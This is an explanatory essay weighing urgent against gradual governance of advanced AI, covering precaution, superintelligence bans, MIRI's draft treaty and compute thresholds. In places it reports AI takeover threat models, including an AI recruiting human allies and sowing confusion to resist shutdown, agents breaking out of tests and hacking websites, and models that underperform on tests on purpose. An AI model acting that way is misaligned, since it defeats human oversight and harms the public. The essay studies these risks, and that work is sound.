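# Urgency versus caution in the governance of advanced AI: moral and strategic arguments

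## The decision: when to govern a technology that is still changing

The governance of advanced AI consists of the laws, agencies, agreements and company commitments that limit how firms and states build and use the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These include today's leading systems and their expected successors, up to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Much of the argument is about whether governments should bind developers now or wait until they know more, since the technology changes from month to month and nobody knows how dangerous its later forms will be.

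Three answers recur. Advocates of urgency hold that binding governance should start now, even if its first form is imperfect. Gradualists hold that rules and institutions should develop step by step as knowledge grows, because hasty ones cause harm. A third group wants governments to build capacity now, in the form of expertise, information and legal powers, but to hold back most binding limits until someone has shown a need for them. People's actual views don't fit neatly into these groups. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, described a range of competing voices rather than two sides.

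Supporters of urgent action and gradualists both claim to be cautious, but about different things, so a general call for caution does little to settle their disagreement. Supporters of urgent action worry about the technology, and would rather accept a clumsy rule than find out too late that a system had escaped control. Gradualists worry about the institutions that would govern it. An agency can outlast the reasons for creating it, a powerful firm can use a licence to its own advantage, and a bad statute can prevent a better one from being passed.

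### The measures in dispute

The proposals run from light duties to heavy ones, roughly in this order.

| Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Developers report what they are building, how they tested it and what went wrong |
| Testing | Developers, outside auditors or officials examine a model for dangerous abilities before release |
| Liability | Developers pay for harm that their systems cause |
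| Licensing | Developers need a permit, which the state can refuse, before they train or release a model |
| A pause | Developers halt or deliberately slow work on more capable AI, by their own choice or under the orders of one or more states |
| An international body | States give an organisation power to set limits, inspect and enforce across borders |

The order is only rough, since harsh liability can burden a small firm more than an easy licence. But a government generally needs to know more to use the stronger measures well. Disclosure gives it information, while licensing requires officials to already have some idea of what a safe model looks like.

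Testing can be a light or strict form of governance, depending on what happens when a model fails. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The scheme was voluntary, and according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), it gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch. Testing of this kind is close to disclosure, but it would become licensing if officials could block a release.

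One person can also consistently favour urgent action on one danger and a gradual approach to another. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), proposed a flexible regulator to oversee development of the most advanced AI, along with defences against the misuse of AI tools for designing biological material. On AI-generated misinformation, it called for more technical work first. Someone may likewise want incident reports next month and think a world AI agency is decades premature.

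### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Technology changes faster than law and institutions can follow, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, attributed the gap both to accelerating technologies and to gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulation and slow courts. Some problems then fall under frameworks that no longer fit them, and others escape meaningful oversight. The EU's AI Act is an example of poor fit. The European Commission proposed it in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with uses such as facial recognition in mind, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, a newsletter essay that draws on a New York Times investigation.

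Even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would have to know what to put in it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, made this problem the centre of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies this argument to AI.

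*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, divides the problem into one of knowledge and one of control. A young technology is easier to change, but its effects show only after firms have sold products based on it at scale and people have rearranged their habits and businesses around them. By then, the same process has created owners, workers and customers with an interest in keeping things as they are. AI has already followed part of this pattern. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites work finding that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment.

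The dilemma does not hold in every case. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to forty years of reasonable success in regulating pollution, where the chemistry of the harm was familiar even when the machines were new, and civil aviation, where a limited number of competent operators built precaution into equipment and routine. The article treats AI as a harder case, listing it among technologies so loosely defined that one name covers very different activities. A rule written for everything called AI will catch harmless uses, miss dangerous ones, and encourage developers to avoid it through small technical changes. This problem applies more to AI in general than to the most advanced systems, which only a handful of companies build. For now, governments know little about the risks of those systems but have few companies to regulate. Supporters of urgency can take this as a reason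 to act while the number is small, and gradualists can answer that having few companies to regulate does not make it clearer what to require of them.

Collingridge wanted decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply when they prove wrong, and he wanted societies to keep several technical options open so that they don't depend on one. He did not think control was hopeless, nor did he recommend early regulation as such. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work. His remedies are relevant to both camps, because a technology can become too entrenched to change, and so can a law once firms have built their compliance departments around it.

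### Four outcomes and two mistakes

A government that decides before the facts are in can end up in any of four positions.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Act now** | Protection, if the measure works | False positive: needless restriction |
| **Wait** | False negative: harm without protection | Justified restraint |

In statistical terms, finding a danger that is not there is a false positive, or type I error, and missing one that is there is a false negative, or type II error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates the two with antivirus software, which can block a harmless program or let a virus through. Scientists ordinarily guard mainly against false positives, because a false belief distorts the body of knowledge in the long run. Several philosophers argue that regulators should guard more against false negatives,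 since treating a dangerous substance as safe can be disastrous.

How far to lean depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss if it strikes, *e* the share of that loss that the measure would prevent, and *C* the cost of the measure, including benefits that people go without. Acting has the lower expected loss when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and the measure costs 1. If the measure would prevent a tenth of the loss, acting is worthwhile at any probability above 1 percent. If bad drafting cuts that share to a thousandth, acting is not worthwhile at any probability. So a gradualist can accept that the danger is large but think the proposed rules would do little to reduce it. This is also why the top left box of the table carries a condition. A misspecified rule, one whose wording fails to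 track the risk, can impose its full cost without preventing the harm. Supporters of urgent action usually focus on *p* and *L*, while gradualists focus on *e* and *C*, so the two sides can talk past each other. The inequality also treats the choice as final, so it leaves out option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

### The precautionary principle

Nobody can measure *p* for a system that does not exist yet. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that, in such cases, allow or require protective action before science has established a danger. *Precautions & nature* counts at least twenty definitions of the principle and finds them incompatible with one another.

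The strong form of the precautionary principle, as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein states it in order to attack it, requires governments to regulate any activity that might endanger health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, leans in this direction. It calls for precautionary measures before anyone has fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Applied to AI, this rule would require a developer to show to some agreed standard that a model is safe before releasing it, which in practice means licensing.

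Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything. Regulation carries risks too, so the principle rules out both acting and waiting. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This reply resolves the contradiction, but anyone applying the principle must still compare the two risks, and the camps in the AI debate disagree about that comparison.

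Decision theory has a more exact version, called maximin, which favors the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the notation above, *p* drops out, and maximin favors acting whenever *e* × *L* exceeds *C*. A one-in-a-billion danger then counts as much as one with even odds. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases where probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is realistic. Advanced AI arguably meets the condition about probabilities. It fits the condition about gains poorly, at least for anyone who expects AI to bring large advances in medicine or income, and people disagree about whether extinction is a realistic threat.

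The cost-weighing form of the precautionary principle is less demanding, and a gradualist could accept most of it. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under the European Commission's more detailed guidelines of 2000, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, officials must first identify the possible harm and evaluate the science, then keep any measure proportionate, examine the benefits and costs of acting and not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. They may shift the burden of proof to the producer, but only case by case. The Commission accepted that "the right answer may be not to act", as quoted in CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*, and it counted a research project or a recommendation as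 a possible precaution.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the principle much further. It argues that the right to life in human rights law obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of extinction, because it may be too late to act once the evidence is conclusive. By contrast, the tech industry group Chamber of Progress had objected that a Californian bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The article's case is stronger as ethics than as settled law, since its own notes cite a World Trade Organization panel's finding that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. Even if states have a duty to act, that duty does not determine which rung of the ladder they should choose.

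### The position in December 2026

The leading AI systems now work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision, and some of their abilities alarm the companies that build them. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. Parekh wrote that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for, and that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July.

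These incidents and warnings from inside the industry intensified the dispute in the autumn. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, but TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted in mid-September that none of them had named a model that would be delayed as a result. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a ban on superintelligence. The dispute did not follow party lines. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the Republican governors of Florida and Utah pressed ahead with state rules, while progressives disagreed about how seriously to take the warnings.

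President Trump's position has shifted. *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (The Markup, 2025) reported that he signed an order against US states' AI laws in December 2025. The voluntary review followed in June. In September he called the risks a "hoax" and told the United Nations that the US would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI, yet he also floated an "AI Force". According to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026), the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry on 29 September, and Vice President Vance praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them.

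The three largest powers in AI regulate its developers to different degrees. The EU has a binding law, but it has delayed some key rules for high-risk uses, and the law largely exempts research and testing before release. China's 2023 Interim Measures imposed duties on companies that offer generative AI to the public but excluded research that stays in the laboratory. The US Congress has passed no general safety law for advanced AI. A bipartisan bill to require safety testing has been stalled since April, and the chairman of the House committee that handles such bills expects no vote before 2027.

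The American executive has meanwhile gone further than its language suggests. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, called the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system, although the administration had not published it and it was unclear which models it covered. On 3 December the chairs of Trump's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, which remains nonbinding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reports that the companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

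## The case for acting now with imperfect rules

Supporters of urgent action want duties that courts can enforce, even before anyone knows how to write them well. They have several arguments for this, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others. The moderates among them want binding safety duties for developers, while others want to prohibit superintelligence altogether.

### How little time there may be

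The case for acting now depends on a forecast of how soon AI could become dangerous. Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. He later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened his Hinton Lectures, part of an annual series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*.

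Christiano thinks some of that danger is close. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, as reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He also sees a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The second figure is higher because it concerns what a system could do, and people might still keep it under control.

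These are one expert's judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. They matter here because legislation is slow. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force, so a law proposed today and moving at the same speed would arrive after Christiano's three years were up. This is a reason to begin with whatever drafts already exist. But if the danger falls within the first year, almost any statute will come too late. Christiano's most immediate request is that companies pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. According to Patel, he argues that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the American developers could then no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

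Christiano also doubts that a government could easily make up for a delay. In a lecture covered by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said a capable system working against the state could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If officials then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the companies. If he is right, waiting leaves a government less able to act later.

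### Unequal stakes

A government can regulate AI too much, too little or in the wrong way. Katja Grace (2026), a researcher who has surveyed AI experts about the future of their field, compares these errors in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" next to those of underregulation. A rule that is simply wrong, she adds, will very often just slow development by accident, which makes it one of the less serious errors too. She concludes that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure that nobody stops AI too much. She is arguing against people who share her fears, many of whom think the sophisticated position is to worry about getting the regulations exactly right.

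Grace holds that the possible loss *L* exceeds the cost *C* by so much that nobody needs to know very precisely how well a rule works. She offers no estimates and says she wrote her points very quickly. Her argument also depends on her claim that a halted AI industry would probably restart. Losing the benefits of AI permanently would make *C* much larger than delaying them would.

### The survival argument

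Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a different argument in a March 2026 essay on "capability restraint", his term for any slowing or halting of work on more powerful AI. He reasons roughly as follows.

1. Safety research takes time. At each stage, developers must learn enough to keep the next generation of systems from destroying or disempowering humanity.
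2. In some realistic scenarios, they will not learn enough unless they slow down considerably.
3. A person who rejects restraint altogether also rejects it in those scenarios.
4. That person therefore accepts that, in those scenarios, humanity dies or loses control of its future.

Carlsmith bluntly summarizes his opponents' position as "our plan is to die" if survival requires restraint. He does not think automating safety research removes the problem, because even if AI systems do most of the research, it still matters how much time they have to do it.

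The argument challenges anyone who says both that the danger is real and that nobody should slow down. It does not work against someone who denies the second step, and Carlsmith says he is not addressing such people. He concludes only that society should have the option of restraint in case stronger evidence shows a need for it, which he calls "building the brakes". This would involve legal power to order a halt and some means of checking that developers obey. A state could have both and never use them, so someone who favours building capacity first can accept the whole argument.

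### What one company cannot do alone

According to Carlsmith, a developer worried about its own models can slow down by itself in two ways. It can "burn a lead", using its advantage over rivals to do safety work, but this gives it only as much time as its lead. Or it can drop out of the race, but the danger from the companies still racing remains. Every company might prefer that they all slow down, and each might still have good reason to carry on. Solving such problems is one of the basic functions of the state, because a law can bind all the companies in a country at once.

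Some people inside the industry are asking for such a law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. One of these employees, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the present path. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also called for more oversight, though not for this bill. Their calls are weaker evidence of a coordination problem than the employees' endorsements, because a large company can gain from rules that burden its smaller competitors, while employees have less to gain from a ban on their own employer's main project.

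Carlsmith would model the law on other dangerous industries, where regulators ask for a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. He thinks a company taking a meaningful risk of killing everyone should produce a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that it should be illegal to go ahead until a neutral third party has certified that the system meets clear standards. He notes that this is vastly more than AI companies have to do now.

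The comparison is persuasive about who should carry the burden of proof, but less helpful about what would count as proof. Engineers know a good deal about how metal fatigues and how reactors lose coolant, but nobody yet knows what evidence would show that a system more intelligent than its examiners is safe. An honest examiner might have to refuse every application, which would make the licence a ban in practice. Someone who shares Carlsmith's fears could accept that, but legislators who thought they were voting for a safety check might not. A national law also leaves foreign developers free to continue, and Carlsmith, though comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, remains fairly pessimistic in absolute terms.

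### A duty in international law

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that states have a duty to regulate AI, whether or not they consider regulation prudent. They base this duty on precaution, which they treat as a general principle of international law, and on the right to life, which they read as requiring states to protect life as well as refrain from taking it.

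The paper does not claim that extinction from AI is probable. It says that most of the experts who warn about extinction consider the risk unclear, and that the risk is generally agreed to be above zero. It cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers in language technology thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The paper finds no law that addresses this danger. The EU's AI Act requires some systems to have a safe means of deactivation but does not deal directly with extinction. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI, does not deal with it specifically either.

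If the duty exists, it shifts the burden of justification to governments that do nothing. But few governments are likely to halt an industry because of a principle whose legal standing is disputed. The argument may be more useful to campaigners and litigants, who could use it to demand that a state explain its inaction.

### Waiting is also a decision

When a legislature passes no law, AI companies decide for themselves how cautious to be. Anthropic's leaders chose to hold back Mythos, but a company can also weaken its safeguards. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models had crossed a danger threshold. Shortly before, OpenAI had announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of its systems, the most dangerous rating in its own framework. Bilge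 writes for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and has every reason to choose alarming examples, but companies are still free to drop any safeguard that no law requires.

The practical alternative to an imperfect statute may be an improvised order that no legislature has debated, because officials also act without new laws. Miotti (2026) reports in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that after Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic had to disable them. The newsletter *AI #170* describes American AI policy as "maximally ad hoc".

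These arguments show that waiting to regulate needs a justification, just as adopting a rule does, but they give no reason to prefer any particular rule. Even without an AI statute, courts can still apply ordinary rules on negligence, defective products and crime to AI developers.

### What the moderates would enact

The moderates would immediately require every developer of advanced AI to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and let outside auditors check its work. Some American states have done part of this. *AI #170* reports that an Illinois bill, SB 315, follows the California and New York laws on advanced AI and adds third-party audits. Stricter moderates would add Carlsmith's certification, so that companies would need approval to proceed. The moderates don't expect to get the details right, but a law that goes out of date in three years will still have protected people in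 the meantime, and legislators can amend it.

A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) falls between safety duties and a ban. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This would give governments more time to deal with safety, job losses and concentrated power.

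### What the prohibitionists would enact

Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, thinks none of this is enough. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges states to act now rather than wait for "another warning shot". In his essay on a treaty, he argues that developers do not understand how their systems work inside, and that research on controlling them is falling behind their abilities. Even if one company found a solution, he says, another could still build an unsafe superintelligence. He concludes that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building one.

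Miotti adds an argument about timing that does not depend on Christiano's forecast. A ban is enforceable today because advanced AI needs a large and visible industry. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The data centres use as much power as small cities and show up on satellite images. Better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could end that dependence within a few years. A government could therefore have good reason to act soon even if superintelligence were decades away.

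Miotti's nuclear precedent is less convincing. He points out that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But several countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent every such failure if a single system were enough to cause extinction.

Legislators in Britain and the United States have introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The British bill, introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel in September 2026, would prohibit developing, deploying or operating it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, support the bill, but the government does not. The American bill goes further by combining a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The pause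 would last until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which developers would need its approval to deploy their systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty for the United States and China that other countries could join later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the treaty's fifteen articles. The central limits are on the computing power used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

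| Operations used | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| More than 10²² in training | Developers report the run; American and Chinese inspectors must approve it and an international body monitors it |
| More than 10²³ in post-training, the further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
| More than 10²⁴ in any training | Prohibited |

These limits are very low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, at least ten times the ceiling, and by 2025 about 30 models had exceeded 10²⁵. The draft would also move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth roughly $500,000) into monitored facilities. It would restrict research on more efficient chips and training methods, while allowing narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Enforcement could include sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes.

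MIRI's proposed treaty includes ways to correct mistakes. The international body could update most definitions, its director could change key thresholds for up to thirty days in an emergency, and the parties would review the treaty every three years. But the United States and China would both have to agree to any fundamental change, so either could keep an outdated limit in place. The other's main remedy would be to leave the treaty, with twelve months' notice.

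MIRI does not expect states to sign all this at once. Its first stage is a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries would also begin to track AI chips and research at home and share limited information. Many people who want to build state capacity first could support these steps, even though they begin the most sweeping proposal.

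### If catastrophe is very unlikely

The strength of the argument from unequal stakes is proportional to the size of the risk. Suppose a law removes a tenth of a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive. The law saves 800 lives on average, so a government willing to spend $10 million to save a life could justify spending $8 billion on it. If the chance is one in a billion, the same law saves less than one life on average and is worth $8 million. Counting future generations would raise both figures, though people disagree about whether and how to count them.

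The survival argument stops working altogether, rather than shrinking, once the scenarios in which humanity needs restraint are no longer realistic. Everyone accepts some remote risks of human extinction, and nobody prepares for all of them. The legal argument appears to hold even then, because it requires only a risk above zero, but nearly any new technology could meet that test. A court would have to consider how large the risk was before deciding what the duty required, so the legal argument also depends on probability.

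The argument about coordination holds up better. Competition can push companies to neglect the risks of fraud, hacking and unreliable products as well as the risk of extinction, and the state can impose duties proportionate to those smaller harms. The moderates would therefore have a case even if Christiano is badly wrong, while the prohibitionists would have almost none, because their proposals give up a great deal to prevent one kind of disaster.

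### If a bad rule can raise the risk

Grace's argument is the most vulnerable to this possibility. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, and a proposed law has a 60 percent chance of cutting it to 9 percent and a 40 percent chance of raising it to 12 percent. On average, the law raises the risk by 0.2 percentage points. The worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger the case against that law. Large stakes favour regulation only if regulation lowers the risk on balance, so the argument depends heavily on Grace's claim that bad rules mostly just slow things down.

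Carlsmith describes several ways restraint could do more harm. It could concentrate control over AI in very few hands, or lose ground to authoritarian states. A clumsy attempt could provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. A slowdown could also create an "overhang", a stock of unused progress that arrives when society is unprepared for it. Grace can reply that these outcomes are rarer than simple delay. She may be right, but this is an empirical question and she presents no evidence on it.

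The survival argument can also count against restraint. If a halt by careful developers would give a reckless rival the lead, then insisting on restraint in every case would also lead to death in some scenarios. Carlsmith accepts this. He thinks the available forms of restraint can be the worse choice even while AI still poses a significant danger. He also disagrees with campaigners who would largely abandon technical safety research to press for a halt, because the main purpose of slowing down is to give that research time.

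The coordination argument still justifies some role for the state, but a national standard makes every company follow the same approach, even where it is mistaken. A duty to protect life would be as much a reason to avoid dangerous rules as to avoid inaction. Audits and incident reports seem the least likely of the proposed measures to raise the risk, although a clean audit can give false confidence.

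The draft American ban on superintelligence reaches well beyond its target. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than greatly exceeding humans at nearly everything, and a prosecutor could argue that today's leading systems already meet it. The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The libertarian magazine Reason points out in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the sponsors themselves have said today's models can automate such research.

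For Grace, a ban that covered existing systems would mostly be unintended slowing. But the bill also covers possessing and funding such systems. Unless another clause exempts safety researchers, it could stop them from studying the models they most need to understand. Its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In November Casar spoke of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. According to Reason, the September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it.

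## The gradualist case: how hasty rules and institutions do harm

Gradualists expect accidents when legislators write rules for something they don't yet understand, such as a bill meant to ban superintelligence that may also outlaw models already on sale. Many gradualists accept that AI is dangerous. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent and considers the use of AI in bioweapons research a real threat. He still thinks most proposals to govern AI are premature.

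### Too little to go on

Ball gave his reasons in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He argues that nobody yet knows what form AI will take or how its economics will work. The companies that sell it might end up like utilities, all offering much the same product, or like Standard Oil, a monopoly. A law passed before this becomes clear could address the wrong problem, such as rogue AI when the greater danger turns out to be a few companies with too much power. It could use the wrong tool, such as regulating models by the computing power used to train them. It could also put the wrong body in charge, one that ends up serving the AI industry.

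His main example is open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Ball thinks that if an AI company were ever worth $50 trillion, wide access to open models might be one of the few checks on its power. But a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it, so a strict safety law could easily make open release illegal and thereby help to concentrate power. Ball admits that open models might turn out to be terrible. He concludes that governments can take small steps now, but that big ones risk locking society into an arrangement nobody wanted.

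This is a good argument against confident legislation, though inaction shapes the industry too. A company can become as dominant as Standard Oil while legislators wait to see whether it will. Ball still accepts early action on unlikely catastrophes, which he thinks markets and insurance handle badly. In government he worked on rules that require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. A determined buyer could evade screening by splitting an order into pieces too short to detect, but Ball accepts using several imperfect defences in a row.

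In his July 2025 essay *A Moving Target*, Anton Leicht argues that the drafters of the EU's AI Act repeatedly wrote rules for the technical approach of the day, only to find that developers had moved on. If the US government asked him for an ideal policy, he could not say whether it should regulate models, whole systems or companies. He supports duties that make sense under any technical approach, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but thinks they fall far short of solving the problem. He thinks conditional rules, which take effect only when a model crosses some threshold, are elegant but work badly. A vague threshold leaves companies guessing, while a precise test gives them a reason to train models to underperform on it. Lawmakers also get little credit for a law that may do nothing for years.

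Leicht concedes that governments might learn which approach matters only when it is too late, and he opposed the proposed moratorium on US state AI laws for that reason. His own forecast that AI agents would work alone on long tasks has also held up fairly well, since the leading companies are selling such agents at the end of 2026. A law written around that forecast would have covered roughly the right technology for at least 17 months. One good guess doesn't prove that legislators could have relied on it, but it suggests that what they need to regulate sometimes changes more slowly than he feared.

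### Later rules, or hardly any

Ball and Leicht want to postpone comprehensive rules until people know more. Ball opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He supported its lighter successor, SB 53, a year later, after new "reasoning" models had impressed him. In *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it*, the mathematician and economist Michael Edesess (2026) proposes that an industry consortium write standards first, with government rules perhaps following as experience accumulates. On this view, new evidence can justify ending the delay. Ball's position is also close to that of the moderates on the urgent side, who also want published safety plans and incident reports.

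Other opponents of early rules would be reluctant to legislate at any time. The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", the title of his 2014 book. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that government should step in only when someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. This reverses the Wingspread statement's burden of proof. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, the law scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) come close to Thierer's position. They think policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that doing nothing may be the best option.

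In 2026, AI agents broke out of tests and hacked outside websites. Gradualists who were waiting for evidence should count these incidents as evidence, while those who distrust legislation in general can regard them as a matter for the courts.

Both groups rely on much the same account of how early rules go wrong. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some, such as work moving abroad, depend on rivalry between states, but several apply to any hasty rule. He calls these dangers "quite plausible" but does not estimate how likely any of them is. He still thinks a short pause could do a lot of good if it came late, when a system exists but before its full release.

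### The misspecified rule

Legislators would like to regulate dangerous models, but nobody can measure the danger of a model before it exists. They can count the arithmetic operations that go into training it, so they write a number of operations into the law. A standard estimate of that number is six times the model's parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) times the tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. For a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is

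6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations,

just under the line of 10²⁶ in SB 1047. The estimate covers the main training run. It leaves out the computing a model does later, when it reasons at length about a question, and developers have learned to get large gains from that. Two models with the same count can therefore differ a great deal in what they can do. Leicht thinks SB 1047 would already have struggled to identify the most advanced models by mid-2025.

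A fixed threshold also covers more developers as computing gets cheaper, so rules meant for a few giants eventually apply to ordinary firms, as Dickinson and Frazier warn. SB 1047 guarded against this by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. But under a cost floor, a model as capable as last year's regulated ones can escape regulation once it becomes cheap to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

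The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 shows how an early rule can end up covering the wrong technology. Record companies feared that digital tape recorders would let people make perfect copies of copies. Congress required the recorders to include a system that blocked second-generation copying, and charged makers and importers a royalty on the machines and blank media. Few consumers bought the recorders, and mass copying took place on computers, which the Act did not treat as recording devices. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, also fell outside the Act because it took its files from a computer's hard drive.

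Supporters of urgency can answer that the Act failed to stop copying but didn't cause it. The court also read the gap for computers as deliberate, so ignorance of the future was only part of the problem. Computing thresholds can serve as a first filter to decide which developers must test and report, and they can be crude if officials adjust them often. Ball would replace the thresholds with duties on companies, which would still apply when the companies changed their methods. A small firm with a dangerous model might not be covered, but legislators could pass such a law today. His criticism of thresholds is therefore a reason to choose a better trigger, but only a weak reason to wait.

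### Lock-in

Badly aimed rules do more harm because legislatures are often slow to repeal them. Dickinson and Frazier explain that a new statute changes what businesses expect, and companies adapt their products to it. Companies also hire compliance staff and buy advice from auditors and law firms. All these people then have a reason to defend the statute, even if it no longer does much for the public.

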